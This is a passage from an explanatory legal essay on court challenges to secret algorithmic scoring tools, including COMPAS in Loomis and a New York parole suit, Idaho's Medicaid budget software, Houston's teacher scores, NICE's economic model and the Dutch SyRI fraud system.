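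Bradley then turned to studies of whether COMPAS works. The usual measure of accuracy is how often a tool ranks a person who reoffends above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is always correct. The state cited a survey in which results for COMPAS ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general scale scored 0.70, the conventional standard, but that the violence scale fell short. ProPublica had analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS in 2012 and had not completed its own validation study.

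Secrecy did not cause that last gap, because a state can validate a tool by comparing the scores of people it has assessed with their later criminal records, and it has both. This weakens Loomis's claim that the secret formula prevented any test of the tool's scientific validity. But Loomis did not have those records, and a study of a whole population could not have shown whether the tool had scored him correctly.

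The court accepted the complaint that the tool, which relies on group statistics, can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. The corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court still allowed judges to consider the score alongside other factors.

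Secrecy hurt Loomis most on the question of gender, because the two sides could not agree on what the tool did. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state contended that it assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against people of the same sex. Adding points for being male raises a man's score, while ranking him only against men can lower it. Suppose his raw score is higher than those of 60% of the men and 80% of the women in the norm data. He ranks at the 60th percentile among men, but at the 70th in a group with equal numbers of men and women.

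The court held that taking gender into account made the tool more accurate, so it did not need to know which account was right. It added that Loomis had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that Horne had relied on gender. Loomis could hardly have proved this, because any such influence would have passed through a formula he was not allowed to see. He had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide that question.

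### The warnings and the two concurrences

The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who uses COMPAS has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report that includes an assessment must also carry a written warning that:

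- the supplier has invoked secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
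- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who reads this knows to be careful but can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. The restrictions are also hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and if the judge decides they can't, they will usually go to prison. Horne reasoned roughly this way when he ruled out probation.

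Horne had seen the department's caution but none of the new warnings. The court upheld the sentence because it concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not be contesting the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, and the dropped charges and Loomis's record gave Horne plenty of other reasons for the sentence. But Horne gave his assurance only after Loomis had challenged him, and a defendant has no way to disprove such an assurance. Rosenberg noted that the Court of Appeals had found that Horne had relied on the assessment.

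Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to distinguish considering COMPAS, which she thought lawful, from relying on it, which she thought unconstitutional. In practice, a judge who relies on a score can describe that as considering it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also revealed that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down without explanation, though Bradley's opinion cites the company's published guide. Abrahamson thought the refusal was a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

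Northpointe's brief would probably not have revealed the weights. A court order for an expert to inspect them in confidence might have, but the court did not discuss that possibility in its ruling. Loomis wanted the court to keep the scores out of sentencing altogether. In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case. That refusal did not endorse the Wisconsin decision, which remained binding only on Wisconsin's courts.

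### The parole applicants get the formula

In March 2018, New York prisoners serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes committed before they turned 18 sued the state's parole commissioners. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to a realistic chance of release once they had shown maturity and rehabilitation, and that the board kept refusing them because of crimes they could not undo. Cravath, a large commercial law firm, represented them with two other lawyers, one of whom taught law at Yale. In September 2019, Judge Vincent Briccetti let two of their constitutional claims proceed to discovery.

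COMPAS was part of the case because New York's rules require the board to consider a prisoner's scores and to explain any decision that departs from them. The applicants alleged that the tool sometimes counted youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had a high score for felony violence, although he had been in the justice system since he was convicted at 13. Northpointe had already produced documents confirming that the tool used age, but they did not show how much weight it gave age.

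On 12 February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce its norm data and the regression models for its general and violent reoffending scales. A regression model is a formula whose weights are fitted to past cases. The applicants could use the weights to calculate how much a younger age raised a score if everything else stayed the same. They could use the norm data, which came from offenders in several jurisdictions, to check whether those offenders were a sensible comparison group for them.

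Under the court's conditions, only eight named lawyers, for the two sides together, could read the material. They could not show it to their clients or file it publicly, and they had to return or destroy it when the case ended. So the parole commissioners, who had to consider the scores at every hearing, could not see how Northpointe produced them either. The lawyers could not interpret the material without an expert, but they needed Northpointe's consent or a ruling from the judge before they could show anything to one.

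### Northpointe's objection to Cynthia Rudin

The applicants chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a well-known critic of COMPAS. She had argued that governments should not use a secret formula when public ones predict reoffending just as well. She and her colleagues had tried to work out from the outside what COMPAS did. She had also said in a talk that Northpointe should be put out of business. The company refused to consent, telling the judge that giving her the material would threaten its "very existence".

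McCarthy called Rudin's comments troubling but overruled the objection. Northpointe had argued that the formulas hardly mattered, since every named applicant except Delima had received favourable scores. McCarthy answered that the applicants could argue that the tool discriminated against young offenders whatever their own scores were. She was less convinced that they needed the formulas to question the commissioners, who, by the applicants' own account, did not know how the tool worked.

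Rudin posed little risk to the company, mainly because she had never worked for a competitor and did not plan to. She had no say in what any rival put into its products. She had sworn to obey the protective orders, had handled confidential data before, and would ruin her reputation if she broke a court order. McCarthy saw no reason to think that someone who wants information to be public will therefore leak it. Accidental disclosure was also unlikely, because the material consisted of specific values that nobody would let slip in conversation. If the material did get out, the company's loss would be financial, and a court could usually remedy it with an injunction or damages.

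McCarthy found that the applicants would suffer more from losing Rudin. It was not clear that other data scientists combined her technical skill with her experience in criminal justice, the case was already three years old, and a replacement would have had to start again.

Nobody decided whether the formulas and data were trade secrets. The applicants' lawyers had initially been willing to assume they were. At the hearing they suggested otherwise, pointing out that Northpointe had already published the inputs to its risk scales, but McCarthy held that they had raised this too late. Conceding the point at the start probably saved months of argument, but a protective order would have been harder to justify for material that was not secret.

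Rudin had offered to keep the files on a password-protected computer, but she was to receive the material on paper and could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it. She could discuss it only with people on the approved list. At the end of the case she had to destroy her notes, and she could not use anything she learned from the material for her other work.

These conditions suit the regression models better than the norm data, because someone with Rudin's training can see immediately from a formula's weights whether being young raises the score, but needs a computer to check whether thousands of records form a suitable comparison group. The parties still had to draft the final terms, but McCarthy described these limits as the minimum.

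### What came of the access

In June 2022, eight months after McCarthy's ruling, the applicants filed their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which they still called COMPAS a "black box". They alleged only "on information and belief", meaning they believed it but had no first-hand knowledge, that the tool sometimes counted youth as an aggravating factor. They may have had better evidence by then, but the protective orders would have stopped them from putting it in a public document. Alternatively, Rudin may not have finished, or her findings may not have helped.

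Delima was no longer among the named applicants. The new example was Demetrius Bennett, who took part in a robbery at 15 and received a medium score for felony violence in 2013. The lawyers also objected that COMPAS counts it against a prisoner if he had no job before prison or is not married, which reveals little about someone who went to prison at 15. A defender of the tool could answer that younger people do reoffend more on average, and that ignoring age would make the scores less accurate, much as the Wisconsin court said about gender. The applicants would reply that accuracy is irrelevant if the Constitution requires the board to judge how much a person has matured.

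The same complaint shows that knowing the formula could solve only part of their problem. Carlos Flores, after whom the case is named, had low scores on every measure and had not broken a prison rule for more than 25 years. The board denied him parole ten times. It released him in June 2018, soon after he sued and more than three years before Rudin got access. The commissioners praised another applicant, Lawrence Bartley, for his low COMPAS score but concluded in the same decision that he would probably break the law again. The board had ignored the tool in these cases, so evidence of a flaw in it would not have helped.

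According to *Flores v. Stanford*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, Briccetti ordered the two sides in February 2023 to discuss a settlement. He also declined, for the time being, to let the applicants represent everyone in their position. The two sides were in mediation that May, where the Clearinghouse's account ends. It still lists the case as ongoing, but they may have settled since. Rudin's analysis does not appear to have become public, and the protective orders would explain why.

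New York has proposed a rule that would make the parole board give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth when it considers people who committed their crimes as minors. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025), at New York University, supported the proposal but asked the state to add that nobody should fare worse for still being young when they come before the board. This request is close to the complaint about COMPAS, though the Center did not connect the proposal with the lawsuit. Such a rule would not reveal how COMPAS treats age.

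### Why the two cases came out differently

Loomis asked a court to hold that using a secret score in sentencing was unconstitutional. Wisconsin used COMPAS across the state, so a ruling in his favour could have opened many other sentences to challenge. The New York applicants only wanted evidence, and McCarthy could give it to them without deciding whether any parole hearing had been unfair.

The burden of proof also fell on different parties. Loomis had to prove that his judge had relied on something improper, and he lost because Horne had given other reasons for the sentence. In New York, Northpointe had to prove that disclosure would harm it. The applicants got the formulas despite their favourable scores, though such scores might have defeated a claim like Loomis's.

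Sentencing law also gave Loomis fewer ways to challenge COMPAS. He argued that it would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial, and the court replied that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A non-profit law office represented him, while the parole applicants had a leading commercial firm that could spend years on discovery.

The applicants won less than Loomis had sought, though. They got the right to have one expert read some papers, and they still had to prove their case. A victory for Loomis would have meant a new sentencing hearing without the scores.

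### Should a company be able to keep secrets from a defendant?

Companies defend secrecy as a way to earn a return on their investment. Northpointe built its models from offenders' records it collected in several jurisdictions, and a competitor with the same material could sell a similar tool without the expense. Fewer companies might then develop one. Defendants could also be worse off, because the alternative may be a judge's intuition. The Wisconsin court pointed out that officials make many criminal justice decisions without any tested facts.

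The public benefit of this secrecy is less clear. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is generally true, an agency could use a formula short enough to print on the assessment.

Rebecca Wexler, who reported on Rodríguez's case, later argued in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2018 that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege. She argues that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking business information unfairly, and a defendant testing the evidence against him is not a competitor. Courts already limit what defendants can demand and can impose a protective order on any information they allow defendants to obtain. A privilege therefore matters mainly when the evidence is relevant and a protective order would have been available, which is when withholding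 it is hardest to justify. Wexler also expects companies to claim too much, because only they know what the supposed secret contains.

One objection to protective orders is that confidential information can leak despite them, and that using them in criminal cases would lead to more leaks. Flores was a single lawsuit with eight lawyers and one expert, whereas thousands of defendants could ask for the same formula in a state that attaches COMPAS scores to its presentence reports. But most of those defendants have no expert to read it, and a court could keep one copy in a secure place for those who do. The makers of the DNA program STRmix accept the risk of a leak and have kept their customers.

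A supplier might also object that defence experts could work for its rivals. McCarthy's approach allows for this, since she would have treated Rudin differently if Rudin had advised another company. Her point about remedies also applies to criminal cases. If a court can order someone to repay the money a company loses through a leak, the company's interest looks weak compared with a defendant's years in prison.

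Abolishing the privilege would not by itself have given Loomis the weights. The parole applicants could use the federal rules on civil discovery, while a defendant awaiting sentence usually has a much narrower right to demand documents from a company. Under European Union law, a court or regulator examines the claimed secret and decides how much of it the person may see.

### The next challenger

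Protective orders make disclosure acceptable to companies by preventing anyone outside the case from using what is disclosed. When the New York case ends, the lawyers must return or destroy the formulas and the norm data, and Rudin must destroy her notes. A prisoner who challenges his COMPAS score next year can learn from McCarthy's opinion exactly what to ask for and how to answer the company's likely objections, but he will not know how much age counts toward his score. He will have to file his own suit, find lawyers and an expert, and persuade another judge, and if he hires Rudin, she will not be able to use what she learned in the New York case.

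This also means courts can reach contradictory results without anyone noticing. A judge in one state might see evidence that a scale treats young people unfairly, while judges elsewhere keep using the same scale with a warning that its method is secret.

Idaho addressed the problem with a 2019 law, which requires the documents and data that a builder used to create or validate a pretrial risk assessment tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A party to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score, and the tool's builder and users cannot invoke trade secrecy to block that party's discovery. Companies that want Idaho's business must accept these terms, so defendants do not have to fight trade secrecy claims case by case.

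The law covers only tools that courts use to decide on bail and conditions of release. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted, Idaho also requires many presentence reports to include reoffending rates for low-, moderate- and high-risk offenders. A defendant in Loomis's position could not use the 2019 law to find out how the state had put him in one of those groups.

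## When fairness requires the scoring method to be disclosed

An Idaho law opened the state's pretrial risk tools to inspection. Where no such law exists, a challenger can argue that an agency acted unfairly by withholding the scoring method, because she could not answer the case against her without it. British and Canadian lawyers call this a breach of procedural fairness, while American lawyers rely on due process, which entitles a person to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". A hearing can fall short of that standard if she does not know what produced her score.

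The argument for disclosure is older than scoring software. In 1982 a US federal appeals court ruled for two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The court held that knowing the laboratory's general methods and cross-examining its director was not enough, because the accuracy of the tests would probably decide the case and the controllers had no way to check it. A federal judge later applied the same reasoning to schoolteachers' scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

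### The prisoners' scoring matrix

Terry May and four other men were serving sentences for murder or manslaughter in minimum-security prisons in British Columbia when the prison service moved them to medium security. They said they had done nothing new to justify the move. The service had reviewed all life-sentenced prisoners in minimum security who had not completed a violent offender programme. Officials told four of the men that a computerised scale had rated them medium security. Officials told May that the scale could not give him a minimum-security rating because he had not completed the programme.

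The men asked for the scoring matrix, which determines how the scale turns facts about a prisoner into a rating. Officials said that none was available, but the matrix existed at the time, according to a summary by the law firm Harper Grey. In *Terry Lee May, et al. v. Warden of Ferndale Institution, et al.* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the men by six votes to three. The majority held that the prison service had breached both procedural fairness and its statutory duty of disclosure.

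The court declared the transfers void without requiring the men to show that the scale had rated them wrongly. That is a large advantage of a fairness argument, since they could hardly have found an error in a matrix they had never seen. But a judge had first rejected their case in September 2001, and Gareth Robinson was still in medium security when the court ordered his return in December 2005.

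The ruling did not immediately change what other prisoners received. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided the case of Khela, another prisoner whom the Correctional Service of Canada had moved without giving him the matrix. The service's *Policy bulletin 451* (2014) then required staff to tell every prisoner facing a security review that he could read the matrix on a CD-ROM in the prison library. Prisoners who cannot go to the library must get a paper copy. A prisoner can now check the scoring and dispute an entry. Prisoners may still need to do so, because a parole officer was using the scale in January 2026, when she recommended maximum security for a prisoner named Conteh in a case before the Nova Scotia Courts.

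### The spreadsheet that nobody could run

Sometimes an agency discloses its method in a form that nobody can test. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to use, decided to restrict certain Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease, after previously recommending them for milder cases too. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, wanted to check the economic model behind the decision, but NICE gave it a read-only spreadsheet.

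Eisai could read the formulas and data, but could not change an assumption and see how the result changed. In a hypothetical case, a model estimates that a drug costs £32,000 for each extra year of good health, and the health service will pay up to £30,000. A company that could run the model might find that the cost drops to £29,000 if the model assumes patients stay at home two months longer before moving into care, and would then know which assumption to dispute. If the company could only read the model, it would have to rebuild it first to find this out.

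*Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, Casemine's summary of the judgment, lists NICE's reasons for refusing. NICE said that it owed confidentiality to the academic institution that had built the model, and that releasing the model would take two or three months and disrupt the timetable. It also said that checking the model's quality was its own job and that no other company had asked to do so.

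The Court of Appeal rejected all of these arguments in 2008. The government had commissioned and paid for the model, and companies had already received the read-only version under a promise of confidentiality. The companies could not comment intelligently on a central part of the decision without testing the model themselves. On the delay, Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* quotes the judges as saying that a court should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations prevail over fairness.

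The court left the guidance in force but ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had consulted. They had 42 days to examine it and comment, after which NICE had to decide again, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE also accepted that it must release executable models on request in future. When the drug company Servier later sued, NICE said it would have liked to disclose a model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of essential data (The National Archives' *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute*). Agencies can avoid this problem by refusing to promise confidentiality when they acquire data.

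### Idaho's budget tool

Eisai had the money and the economists to examine a model. The plaintiffs in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case in the US District Court for the District of Idaho, were adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home with support from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each year the state health department used software to cap its spending on each of the scheme's roughly 3,600 participants.

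An assessor visits the person, usually talks to a relative or guardian, and ticks boxes about needs such as feeding, dressing and nursing. The software starts from a fixed sum, which the department calls the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget.

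In 2011 the department cut people's budgets without telling them why. Their lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged that some budgets fell by as much as 42% and that the department had called its method secret. Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts until the department could explain each one, and later extended the order to everyone in the scheme. That restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers helped bring the case. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that a notice must say why a budget has fallen.

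The lawyers then investigated the tool, relying heavily on testimony from the department's own analyst, Derrick Snow. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had impossible figures, including a budget of $24 million for one person, or identity numbers that matched nobody. The software could use only 733 records. Winmill put the loss at 66%, apparently counting only the records left after the first 1,300 were discarded. Counting all 3,512, the loss was 79%.

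Snow argued that the remaining sample was large enough to be statistically significant. But a large sample can still be biased if the missing records differ from the others, and Snow had found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The department also pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, and Winmill replied that hundreds of people could still have too little. The department itself estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% to 15% of participants. Before the department abolished a stage of human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The department had never checked how many people were getting too little, and it had followed legal advice to stop planned testing once the lawsuit began.

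Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that using it to cut people's benefits was arbitrary and violated due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix it, so he told the department to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan for improving and regularly testing it. He said he would impose a remedy if they could not agree.

Winmill also considered a booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. The department let people look at particular questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher said that copying would reduce its sales. Winmill noted that assessors added up the scores by hand, and that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He ordered a plan that would let people see the parts they needed and present them to the hearing officer.

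In a partial settlement, the department agreed to let people in the scheme and the public inspect and copy its budget-setting models and methods. Disclosure alone would have helped many participants little, because almost 39% had no legal guardian and one coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Winmill therefore required the department to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. Hearing officers also could not change a budget, only send it back.

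The claimants won $400,234.26 in legal fees, partly for investigating the tool, which most people challenging a single decision could never afford to do. The department promised a new system in 2016, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had yet to introduce a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Bloch-Wehba found that American courts had repeatedly required standards that people could know and challenge, in disputes over health care, schools and welfare. Home-care recipients in Arkansas brought one of the best-known of these cases.

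### Dropping the tool instead of opening it

Idaho could disclose its tool because the state had built it. Houston's school district did not have the information its teachers wanted. It paid SAS, a software company, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS compared the pupils' progress with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest category. If two teachers fell 3 points short of the average, but one had a standard error of 1.49 and the other 1.51, their results would be −2.01 and −1.99. Only the first would be in the lowest category, although the teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between such results.

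SAS kept the program and its equations secret from teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores. The union requested the material in the lawsuit and under the state's public records law. Both times, the district replied that the material was a trade secret and that it did not have a copy. The teachers' expert, Rothstein, had far more access to the code than a teacher would get but still could not reproduce the scores. The district conceded that a teacher would not be able to reproduce them either.

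The judge concluded that a teacher needed the data behind everyone's scores, not only her own file, to verify her score. SAS calculated the scores together, so correcting one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. The district had told teachers that it would not rerun the analysis promptly because it would have to pay for it again.

The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed, but held that SAS's trade secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency makes such decisions with a secret algorithm, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This greatly weakens the argument about commercial harm. The supplier loses only the use of its product for such decisions, so a court does not need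 to decide whether the material is secret or how to prevent a leak.

The judge did not order the district to do so. He allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to proceed to trial and rejected their other claims. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

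The teachers got job protection but no evidence. By 2014, twelve union members with permanent contracts had faced dismissal over low scores and had resigned, retired or moved to other posts. They still could not tell whether SAS had scored them correctly. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at particular risk of low scores. Whether it did also went unanswered, although SAS supplied a similar system to Tennessee. Abandoning a tool protects the people it would have affected next, but it does little for those who need to prove that an old decision was wrong or who are subject to the same software elsewhere.

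### When the agency has the secret

An agency that holds the information has less excuse for withholding it. US Customs and Border Protection accused Royal Brush, an importer, of passing off Chinese pencils as Philippine ones to avoid duties. Officials visited the Philippine factory in 2018 and concluded that it could not have made so many pencils. The agency gave the company a copy of their report, but removed the numbers used to work out the factory's capacity, the final figures and the photographs. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, considered the redacted report in *Royal Brush Manufacturing, Inc. v. United States* (2023).

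Customs said it had to protect the factory's confidential business information. It also argued that it could disclose such material only if a statute or regulation provided for protective orders (Federal Circuit, *Errata*, 2023, a correction to the judgment). Judge Timothy Dyk called the use of undisclosed facts "a clear violation of due process" (quoted in Bodden, *Federal Circuit Holds Importer's Due Process Rights Violated in EAPA Case*, 2023). The court held that the Constitution required disclosure whatever the Trade Secrets Act said, and that Customs could limit that disclosure with a protective order. It sent the case back so that Royal Brush could see the figures and answer them with its own evidence.

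The ruling helped the next importer more than the New York parole order helps the next prisoner. Trade Law Daily (2024) reported in January that the government had admitted the same fault in a case about wooden cabinets, so the company didn't have to argue the point from the beginning. The case then went back for reconsideration.

An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that people could use Royal Brush, a case about a factory inspection rather than an algorithm, to obtain algorithms that contractors claim as trade secrets. The main obstacle it identifies is that an agency may not have the information. Customs had the photographs and figures in Royal Brush, but Houston had nothing to hand over. Until courts settle what happens in that situation, the essay advises agencies to write disclosure into their contracts. They would have to do this before any dispute, since a supplier has little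 reason to agree to it afterwards.

### Publishing without being asked

All of these challengers had to ask for the information and then sue over the refusal. In the Netherlands, the Council of State (Raad van State, 2017), the highest general administrative court, put the duty to provide it on the government instead. The case was about permits for activities that deposit nitrogen on protected nature sites. The authorities relied on AERIUS, a program that partly automated these decisions, as *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), a Dutch law article, explains.

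The objectors disputed the government's assumptions about how far nitrogen levels would fall and how much room this left for new permits. Such assumptions can be hard to find even if nobody claims they are secret, because they are built into the software. The court saw a danger that people would be unable to tell how the program had reached a result, and so could not challenge it on equal terms. It held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without being asked. It postponed its final decision because it referred questions about European nature law to the EU's Court of Justice.

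Under this duty, an objector can give the assumptions to her own expert before deciding whether to sue. She doesn't have to show first that they are relevant, the requirement that stopped the Canadian visa applicants. Later objectors can use the same material. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had ignored this part of the ruling while discussing the rest at length.

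The Raad van State, which also advises the government on legislation, later recommended that each decision explain which algorithms the agency used and which data came from other agencies. It worried that people would otherwise have to prove their innocence whenever a system made a mistake. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that new rules would add little because agencies already had to support the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision.

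### Where the argument is strongest

In the American cases, challengers did best when the score nearly determined the outcome and they stood to lose something the law already entitled them to. Medicaid recipients were legally entitled to their benefits, and Houston teachers were entitled to their jobs while their contracts lasted. In Idaho, the software set the budget. Houston's lawyers argued that a score was only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The judge said it "beggars belief" that an officer would feel free to disregard the score, because the district aimed to get rid of 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective and defined ineffective by the score.

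In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's view, Eric Loomis met neither condition. The court accepted that his judge would have passed the same sentence without the COMPAS scores, and the Houston judge later called the tool a "non-determinative" factor in Loomis's case. Loomis had also pleaded guilty, so he was not entitled to probation or to a shorter term within the legal limits.

It is hard to see why a teacher's contract should get more protection than the liberty of someone facing six years in prison. Like Loomis, the Canadian prisoners had been convicted, but the Supreme Court of Canada still protected their "residual liberty", the freedom that a prisoner keeps inside prison. They had some advantages over Loomis, because a statute required the prison service to share what it relied on, and officials had given the rating as the reason for four of the transfers.

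The agency often holds the evidence of whether a score was decisive. The Houston union had internal documents on the district's targets and could show that the district judged principals by whether they met them. Loomis had only what his judge had said in court. An agency that keeps such targets out of its files, or calls every score advisory, will be harder to challenge even if its staff follow the scores just as closely.

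Courts outside the United States do not always ask whether the challenger has an entitlement. Eisai had no right to a favourable recommendation, but it won because NICE had chosen to consult companies and the model was central to NICE's decision. The Dutch objectors were contesting permits given to other people.

Fairness also gives people only a limited right to challenge the quality of a tool. The Houston judge held that teachers were entitled to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. Whether the scores measured good teaching was a separate question, on which the Constitution requires only that a policy be rational. He found that it allows governments to use "blunt tools". Rothstein had conceded that there was good evidence linking the scores to teachers' effect on test results. Winmill went further in Idaho, but he had the department's own estimate that its tool failed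 up to 15% of the people who depended on it.

### Would people cheat?

The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet warned against "teaching to the test", meaning that people who knew the questions would prepare their answers. This worry is reasonable because assessors rely partly on what relatives tell them, and a family that knew the scoring could say that someone never manages a task when he often does. The department reassesses everyone annually, so families could do this every year.

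Winmill's solution was to release only the relevant scoring pages, under a protective order. The family could still learn the questions, but relatives had already heard them at the interview, and the department let them review some of the questions and answers afterwards. Banning the booklet from the hearing therefore did little to prevent cheating, and made it impossible to prove that an assessor had added up the scores wrongly.

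The objection is weaker for the Canadian scoring matrix, since a prisoner who learns from it that he needs to complete a violent offender programme can enrol in one. Houston's teachers already knew that the district judged them on test results, so any temptation to drill their pupils existed whether or not they saw the formula. They had complained that the system was too vague to show them how to earn a higher rating, but the judge rejected that claim.

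None of these courts had to decide whether an agency must reveal how it chooses whom to investigate. Royal Brush came closest, but the secrets in that case were another company's production figures, and disclosing them would not have helped anyone evade customs. The objection that disclosure helps people avoid detection is harder to answer for tools that look for fraud, and the Dutch government relied on it to keep SyRI's risk model secret.

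## The SyRI judgment: a welfare-fraud system the court could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government system that linked files from several agencies to pick out people to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it had no binding effect, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The claimants and the judges never saw the risk model.

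### From linked files to a risk report

Dutch agencies were already comparing files before SyRI. A project begun in 2005 compared water companies' consumption figures with other records to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Legislation gave SyRI its own legal basis from January 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) reports that the data protection authority and the Raad van State had raised major objections. An article on OpenGlobalRights says that parliament passed the legislation without meaningful debate.

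According to The Hague District Court (2020), two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, formed an alliance and asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a project. They had to specify the risk model, its indicators (facts that make some circumstance plausible) and the data they would supply. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, education, pensions and debts.

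A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged the files and pseudonymised them, replacing names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It then checked the coded records against the risk model. Using a separate key, the foundation restored the identities of only the people the model flagged and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate. The analysts decided who was worth investigating, and the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each of those people. Police and prosecutors could also ask for the reports.

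The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette. Municipalities could also send residents a model letter, as happened in one Rotterdam project, but the law did not require it. The law also did not require anyone to tell a person that SyRI had processed her data or that a risk report about her existed. The report could stay in a register for two years. She could ask whether she was in the register, but would probably do so only if she already had some reason to suspect it.

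### What the claimants knew and what the state withheld

The claimants sued in March 2018. They included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and two well-known authors. The FNV trade union joined later that year.

The claimants could read the legislation, its official explanatory notes, the Gazette notices and the Raad van State's advice. The notes gave a few examples of indicators: two people on benefits who lived together but were registered at different addresses, a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, and a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered several vehicles in a short time. The claimants did not know which indicators any actual project had used.

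The state also told the court that the model gave points for each indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and that a record became a potential hit if its score reached a predetermined cut-off. Like the claimant in the invented benefits example, someone who found a mistake in her data could not tell whether the mistake had caused the hit without knowing the points and the cut-off.

The state would not disclose the model, its indicators or the data used in particular projects, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. This was a reasonable worry about the points and the cut-off, since knowing them would help a fraudster stay just below it. It was less convincing for the kinds of facts that officials compared, because the government had already published examples.

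The two sides also disagreed about how SyRI worked. The claimants called it an untargeted dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software learns its own patterns from data. The state said SyRI compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The court said it could not tell whether the state was right, because the state had not disclosed the model or any other information that the judges could objectively verify.

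### The reasoning under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an accepted purpose, such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued about whether the state could justify the interference.

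The court agreed with the state on several points. The claimants had not contested the state's estimates of fraud, which included €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. The court accepted that fraud on this scale created a pressing need for action. It rejected the argument that the state first had to prove that SyRI caught fraudsters. Relying on what ministers had told parliament, it also accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time.

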